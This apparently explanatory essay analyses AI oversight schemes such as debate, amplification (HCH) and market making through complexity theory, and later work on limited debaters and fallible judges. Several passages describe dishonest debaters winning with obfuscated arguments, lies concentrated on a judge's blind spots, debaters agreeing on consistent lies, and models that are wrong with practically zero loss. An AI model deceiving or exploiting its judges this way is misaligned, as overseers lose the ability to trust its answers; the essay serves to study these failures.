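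Weak HCH therefore accesses exactly EXP, provided that every chain of subquestions ends. Circular strategies need separate treatment. Suppose a person answers "what is half of 90?" by asking "what number doubled makes 90?", and answers that by asking for half of 90. The table stays blank for both questions. A model that answers 45 to both minimises the loss, but so does a model that answers 40 to both.

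The 1981 theorem also suggests that weak HCH's lead over debate has little to do with using recursion instead of argument. An alternating machine can represent a game in which one player chooses the branch at some splits and the opponent chooses at the others. If two debaters could take exponentially many turns while the judge checked only one short disputed step, debate would reach EXP too. With polynomial depth, both schemes reach PSPACE. The polynomial-depth comparison is more relevant to training, at least if each round of amplification adds one level to the tree, because 2¹⁰⁰⁰ levels would then take 2¹⁰⁰⁰ rounds.

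### Pointers and strong HCH

In strong HCH, a message can contain pointers to data of any size. A pointer stays short however much data it refers to, so Hubinger can go back to the first strategy and pass the whole tape along by pointer.

The tape now consists of two chains of records, one for the cells to the left of the head and one for those to the right. Each record contains a symbol and a pointer to the next record outward. To move the head right, a person makes a record of the symbol the machine has just written and adds it to the front of the left-hand chain. The person then takes the first record off the right-hand chain, and its symbol is now under the head. This takes the same few operations whether the tape has ten cells or 10¹⁰⁰. The next copy receives the state, the current symbol and a pointer to each chain.

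The tape can now be any length, so the strategy works for any machine that always halts, and strong HCH accesses R. This requires unlimited storage and pointers that nobody can tamper with. If a model could alter the data behind a pointer, a person could carry out every step correctly and still simulate the wrong machine.

Debate with pointers does slightly better and reaches RE. To find out whether a polynomial equation has a whole-number solution, each person in strong HCH could try one combination of numbers and, if it fails, ask a copy to continue with the next. If a solution exists, someone eventually finds it. If none exists, the chain never ends and everyone repeats the next person's reply. A model then minimises the loss by answering "yes" all along the chain, but also by answering "no" all along it. This strategy fails because Hubinger's definition requires every optimal model to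 be right.

In the debate, Alice must produce a solution, using pointers if the numbers are too long to read, and Bob points out any error in the arithmetic. If no solution exists, Alice loses, so the judge never waits for an endless search. This assumes optimal play, under which Alice finds a solution if one exists. Chandra and colleagues proved that alternating machines with no limits on time or memory also reach RE.

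### The corrected list

Hubinger's second post moved three proposals from PSPACE to EXP.

| Proposal | How it works | List of 16 July 2020 | List of 22 July 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation learning | The model copies answers that the human gives unaided | P | P |
| Debate | Two models argue and the human picks a winner | PSPACE | PSPACE |
| Amplification (weak HCH) | The model copies answers that the human gives with the model's help | PSPACE | EXP |
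| Approval-based amplification | The human scores the model's answers with the model's help | PSPACE | EXP |
| Recursive reward modelling | One model learns to predict the scores of a human who has AI help, and another learns to score well | PSPACE | EXP |
| Market making | One model predicts what the human will conclude, and another looks for arguments that would change the prediction | EXP | EXP |
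| Debate with cross-examination | Each debater can question separate copies of the other | NEXP | NEXP |
| Amplification (strong HCH) | As in weak HCH, but messages can contain pointers | R | R |
| Market making with pointers | As in market making, but messages can contain pointers | R | R |

The four proposals at EXP all use the strategy of asking about one cell at a time. In approval-based amplification, the human works out an answer with that strategy and scores the model's answer by how close it is to their own, so the best-scoring answers are the ones weak HCH would give. For recursive reward modelling, Hubinger considers tasks with a single action, where the first model can learn exactly those scores and the same proof applies.

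Market making needs a different argument because its second model chooses what the human hears. The human listens only to arguments that derive the machine's state at a given step from the first model's predictions about earlier steps. If the earlier predictions are right and the next one is wrong, the second model can point out the mistake and change the human's mind. The first model can prevent this only by predicting step 0 correctly, then step 1, and so on to the end.

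The four results share a strategy, so they provide little independent support for one another, and an objection to the strategy would apply to all of them. The list also can't show that one proposal is weaker than another unless the weaker one has a known upper limit. Ordinary debate has an upper limit of PSPACE, and the table-filling argument gives one for weak HCH.

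## Whether the results carry over to trained models and human judges

The theorems for debate and HCH assume that the models have reached the optimum and that the human follows instructions perfectly. Trained models have limited computing power and learn from a limited number of verdicts, given by people who make mistakes. In 2020, readers of Hubinger's first list argued in the comments about what the theorems mean under these conditions.

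### Literal results or analogies

One commenter argued that the safety arguments for HCH, debate, market making and recursive reward modelling don't show that any model people could build would be safe. In the commenter's view, those arguments are about the models that training would produce if it reached the optimum. Such models would solve problems outside P, and the commenter reasoned that nobody can build a machine that does that.

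"Solves" here means solving large cases in a reasonable time, since any laptop can run a program for a problem outside P but take too long to finish. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) cite the extended Church–Turing thesis, the hypothesis that a Turing machine, or a quantum version of one, can efficiently simulate any physical computer. They argue that if the thesis is true, even a superhuman AI is unlikely to solve the worst cases of the hardest problems in NP, let alone those in PSPACE. When an AI seems to solve such a problem, as AlphaFold does in predicting protein shapes, they think it has learned which cases tend to occur in nature.

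The main reply in 2020 was that P is only a stand-in for what people can do unaided. On that reading, the first premise becomes "nobody can build a machine that solves problems people can't solve", which is far less plausible. The critic answered that Hubinger's post literally assumes humans can solve everything in P. If that were true and no machine could go beyond P, no machine could do anything a human can't. The other commenter thought the assumption about humans should be dropped. A person can solve any SAT logic puzzle with fewer than ten clauses, although SAT is one of the hardest problems in NP, but can't multiply a trillion numbers together, although that problem is in P. A complexity class describes how the work grows as inputs get longer, whereas a person has a fixed amount of time and attention.

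This weakens the critic's argument, but it also means that "debate reaches PSPACE" isn't literally true of any human judge. Another commenter imagined a general AI that invents and runs the first good program for estimating the efficiency of a wind turbine. The problem was in P all along, so its complexity class doesn't show what the AI contributed.

Hubinger agreed that arguments about optimal models don't necessarily apply to real ones, but he didn't think this counted against the proposals. He thought researchers need to find guarantees that also hold for models that aren't optimal. He described his proofs as something like analogies that help people judge how powerful the proposals are in theory. The commenter who had defended the analogy compared Hubinger's proofs to convergence proofs in reinforcement learning. Real systems break the conditions of those convergence proofs, but the commenter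 had much more faith in an algorithm that engineers had adapted from one with such a proof than in one that never had a proof.

If the proofs are analogies, it matters how closely each one resembles the scheme in use. The same commenter found the HCH proofs less convincing for this reason. In the debate proof, two debaters narrow a disagreement until the judge can settle it, which is also why people expect debate to reward honesty in practice. In the HCH proofs, each person looks up one rule of a Turing machine and reports one cell of its tape, which is not how anyone expects people to review a lease. The EXP result therefore shows how much a deep enough tree can compute with short messages, but gives little reason to think that people can split real questions into parts.

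### Debaters with limited computing power

Later work on debate supplies some of the guarantees Hubinger asked for. Under Theorem 1, the honest debater may need unlimited computing power. To defend a true claim about a program that runs for 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps, Alice has to know the memory contents halfway through, while a liar can make them up. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents protocols in which the honest debater can win with polynomial work, even if the opponent has unlimited computing power. The debate is "doubly efficient" because the judge also does little work, much less than the debaters.

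Suppose a task takes *T* steps and *S* cells of memory, and some steps depend on a human's answer to a question of ℓ bits. The protocols have these costs, leaving out constant factors:

| Setting | Honest debater's time | Judge's time | Questions put to humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human answers never vary | *T* log *T* | *S* log *T* | A fixed number |
| Human answers never vary, with cross-examination | *T* log *T* | ℓ log *T* | A fixed number |
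| Human answers vary, with cross-examination | *K*²*T* log *T* | *K*² + ℓ log *T* | *K*² |

The first protocol is the halving method. In the second, Alice writes out every step and the judge checks only the one Bob disputes, as in debates over circuits.

The third protocol allows for disagreement among people. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a researcher who asks an AI to combine the studies on whether caffeine helps students learn, leaving out any study with a clear methodological flaw. Alice leaves one out and states that a human would see a clear flaw in it with probability ¾. If Bob objects, human raters look at that study, and Alice wins if the share who see the flaw is close enough to ¾. *K* measures how sensitive the final result is to human answers. If *K* is 2, shifting the probability of every human answer by one percentage point shifts the probability of the final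 result by at most two points. The protocol saves the judge work only if *K* grows more slowly than the square root of *T*.

When *K* is fixed, the number of human answers doesn't grow with the length of the task, but it can still be huge. With the constants that Brown-Cohen and colleagues give and *K* equal to 1, the judge has to notice when Alice's probability is off by 1 in 600, which takes about 20 million human answers to the disputed question. This figure isn't a forecast, because the theorem is about growth and they also checked a version of the proof by computer with different constants, but it is far more answers than a few raters could give about a caffeine study.

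These protocols also cover fewer tasks than Theorem 1. They apply only when a sufficiently patient human could have checked all the written reasoning, which excludes most of the harder problems in PSPACE. The debaters must also predict human judgements very accurately. Within those limits, debate saves human time without requiring debaters to have impossible computing power.

### Obfuscated arguments

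Outside those limits, lying can take less computation than refuting the lie. Researchers discovered this in OpenAI experiments where people debated physics puzzles, Irving said in a 2026 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. Barnes and her colleagues kept finding ways for dishonest debaters to win and changing the rules to stop them, until they found a strategy they couldn't block. The dishonest debater gave a long, complicated argument that sounded right but contained a flaw neither debater could locate. When the honest debater said there must be a flaw, the liar replied that an opponent who knew of one would be able to point to it. Barnes and Christiano named this the obfuscated arguments problem in 2020.

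The halving method has the same weakness. Let *N* be a 600-digit number that is the product of two large primes, and suppose neither debater can find them. Alice claims that *N* is prime because it has no factor between 2 and 10³⁰⁰. She splits that range in two and claims there is no factor in either half. Bob can run a quick test that shows *N* isn't prime, but the test doesn't reveal a factor, so he doesn't know which half to dispute. To win, he would have to guess correctly about 1,000 times in a row, because after one wrong guess Alice would be defending a true claim.

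In this case Bob can show the judge the test, but without such a shortcut he has no effective reply. The judge can't solve the problem by rejecting every long argument in which nobody can find a flaw, because that would reject sound arguments too.

In 2025 Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed a remedy called prover–estimator debate. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into smaller ones. Bob, the estimator, gives each a probability instead of having to say which is false. Alice then disputes one of his estimates as too high or too low, and the debate continues on that smaller claim. Suppose her argument has 1,000 steps, one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob can give every step a probability of 99.9%. If the steps are independent, the whole argument has only a 37% chance of being sound. Alice can't gain by disputing any single estimate, because she knows no more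 than Bob does.

But Bob could give the same estimates when all 1,000 steps are true. Each would be too low by only a tenth of a percentage point, so Alice would gain almost nothing by correcting one. The guarantee therefore needs a stability assumption: small changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims don't change the conclusion much. Under that assumption, an honest debater can win with about as much computing power as the opponent uses. An argument that rests on many separate pieces of evidence may be stable, but one that fails if any of its 1,000 steps fails is not. The assumption resembles the robustness condition of Chen and colleagues and is a problem for similar tasks, such as the contract that a single bad passage can ruin.

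Irving was involved in both debate protocols, but he told 80,000 Hours in 2026 that there was still no good solution to obfuscated arguments. He expects that the problem could also affect amplification and any other method that uses models to help supervise models beyond human ability.

The factoring example shows how amplification could fail. Suppose the model answers "no" whenever someone asks whether *N* has a factor in a given range. A person who asks about the two halves of a range gets "no" twice and also concludes "no", so the model's answer matches that of the person it is supposed to imitate. Their answers differ only when the range has shrunk to the factor itself and the person does the division. Training on a random sample would almost certainly miss that question, because it is one among about 2 × 10³⁰⁰. The model would be wrong about *N* even though its loss was practically zero.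 Hubinger's theorem excludes this model because its loss isn't exactly minimal, but developers would have no way to detect the difference.

Both debate protocols come with guarantees for limited models. Nobody appears to have proved similar guarantees for HCH or amplification, even though weak HCH has a higher complexity class than debate.

### Learning what the judge accepts

A winning strategy that takes little compute is useful only if training finds it. Lechner and colleagues point out that earlier theory mostly studied debaters who already know how the judge decides. In their model, the debaters know only a set of possible judges that includes the real one. In each round they receive a new question, Alice proposes an answer and argues for it, Bob argues against it, and both see the verdict. Nobody tells them the true answer. Lechner and colleagues count the rounds in which Alice's answer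 is wrong.

The researchers found that rewarding each debater for winning may not be enough. In one example, Alice has two possible arguments about a single question. One is unbeatable if she pairs it with the true answer. If she uses the other, weaker one, Bob's reply decides the verdict. Suppose Bob tries only to limit his worst-case losses. In the worst case, Alice plays perfectly and he loses every round whatever he does, so any strategy counts as optimal, including always conceding. There is a one in four chance that Alice starts with the false answer and the weaker argument. If Bob always concedes, she wins and has no reason to change, so she keeps giving the false answer. Lechner and colleagues solve this by scoring Bob on regret, which ignores the rounds he could not have won. The expected number of mistakes is then at most 1.5, however long the debates continue.

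A second example shows that regret has its own problem. The debaters don't know the answer to one question, but the judge always gets it right, whatever they argue. They know that the answer to every other question is "no", but Alice has to guess which of two arguments Bob can't beat. She can't avoid losing half the rounds on those questions, so no strategy can guarantee her a better record overall. So a strategy that guesses at random every time the unknown question comes up also counts as optimal, even though half its answers to that question are wrong, while debaters who cooperate make at most one mistake.

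In this example, the training objective allows opponents to fail but doesn't force them to. Alice could repeat the judge's first verdict on the unknown question and still be optimal by the same standard. The example is therefore weaker than Lechner and colleagues' description of it as a case where opponents can't learn and partners can.

Lechner and colleagues suggest that developers explore training with cooperating debaters. In 2018, Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both debaters for honesty and thought it made matters worse. Developers have no independent definition of honesty to reward, so the two debaters could agree on a consistent set of lies. The cooperating debaters in the 2026 theorems don't do this because their objective is to minimise the number of wrong answers, which nobody in the theoretical model can observe. The theorems therefore assume that debaters already have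 the objective that training is supposed to give them.

The 2018 paper acknowledges that competition can also go wrong during training. Both debaters might learn to be honest, then forget how to expose lies because there are none to expose. One of them could then return to lying and win for a while. Training against older versions of the opponent sometimes prevents such cycles, but Irving and colleagues knew of no theory guaranteeing that self-play settles at the optimum. They hoped that debaters close to the optimum would still try to be honest and merely miss some arguments, but called this hope "far from a solid argument".

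### Judges who make mistakes

Lechner and colleagues also study what happens when some verdicts are wrong. Let *d* be the worst-case number of mistakes that the best deterministic learner makes when every verdict is right. For any *d*, they construct a set of possible judges for which *k* wrong verdicts force every learner to make on the order of *dk* mistakes. They also prove that cooperating debaters can always keep the expected number of mistakes below 16*dk*.

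In ordinary online learning, where the learner is told the answer after each round, wrong feedback does far less damage than in debate. Suppose there are 100,000 rounds, the feedback is wrong in 1% of them, and *d* is 20. Ignoring constant factors, an ordinary learner makes about 1,160 mistakes, or 1.16%, while a debate learner can make 20,000, or 20%. These are worst cases, with judges chosen to make learning hard, and nobody has measured the effect in trained models. But they show that a judge who is right 99% of the time won't necessarily produce a model that is nearly as accurate.

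In 2018, Irving and colleagues listed fallible judges as a reason to worry about debate. People tend to accept arguments whose conclusions they already believe. If Alice opens with a popular falsehood, Bob's reply may depend on premises that both debaters accept but the judge doesn't. The PSPACE theorem suggests that above some level of judging ability, only the models' capacity limits debate, but Irving and colleagues didn't know whether people reach that level. They suggested taking a majority vote of several judges, giving better judges more weight, and training judges. A majority vote corrects errors that only a minority of judges make, but not a bias that most of them share.

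Some debates may also be too technical or too long for a human judge to follow. Irving and colleagues imagine a dispute over a proof thousands of pages long, in mathematics the judge has never studied. The debaters can narrow the dispute to one inference, and a judge who doesn't know the terms might still see whether the conclusion follows. In a debate of 100 statements, the judge might be able to follow only three at a time. In theory that is enough for PSPACE, as long as each statement has polynomial length, because the judge can check that each step follows from the last. But they suspect that people would judge less reliably this way.

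Their own experiment with handwritten digits shows that strong play can exploit a judge's weaknesses. The classifier's errors were spread fairly evenly across the digits when it saw random pixels, but when debaters chose the pixels, the successful lies were concentrated on the digits 8 and 9. The rules let debaters reveal only pixels that formed part of the digit, so an honest debater couldn't point to a blank space where an 8 would have had a stroke. Irving gave 80,000 Hours a similar example, in which a Go program that trains for long enough against an opponent of fixed strength learns tricks that beat that opponent, then loses badly to a strong one.

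In a forum comment on the same complexity classes, Irving describes the human as a "choosable" polynomial-time algorithm. In practice, developers can choose only the judge's instructions, and the judge will still have blind spots. Brown-Cohen and colleagues allow human answers to vary at random, but leave open what happens if people are consistently wrong about some questions.

By 2026 Irving thought that no existing oversight method had been proven, even in a simplified setting, to keep working as models became superintelligent. He also didn't think current experiments could show whether any of them would. People can exchange dozens or hundreds of points in a debate, he told 80,000 Hours, but the accuracy of current models drops sharply after a few turns.
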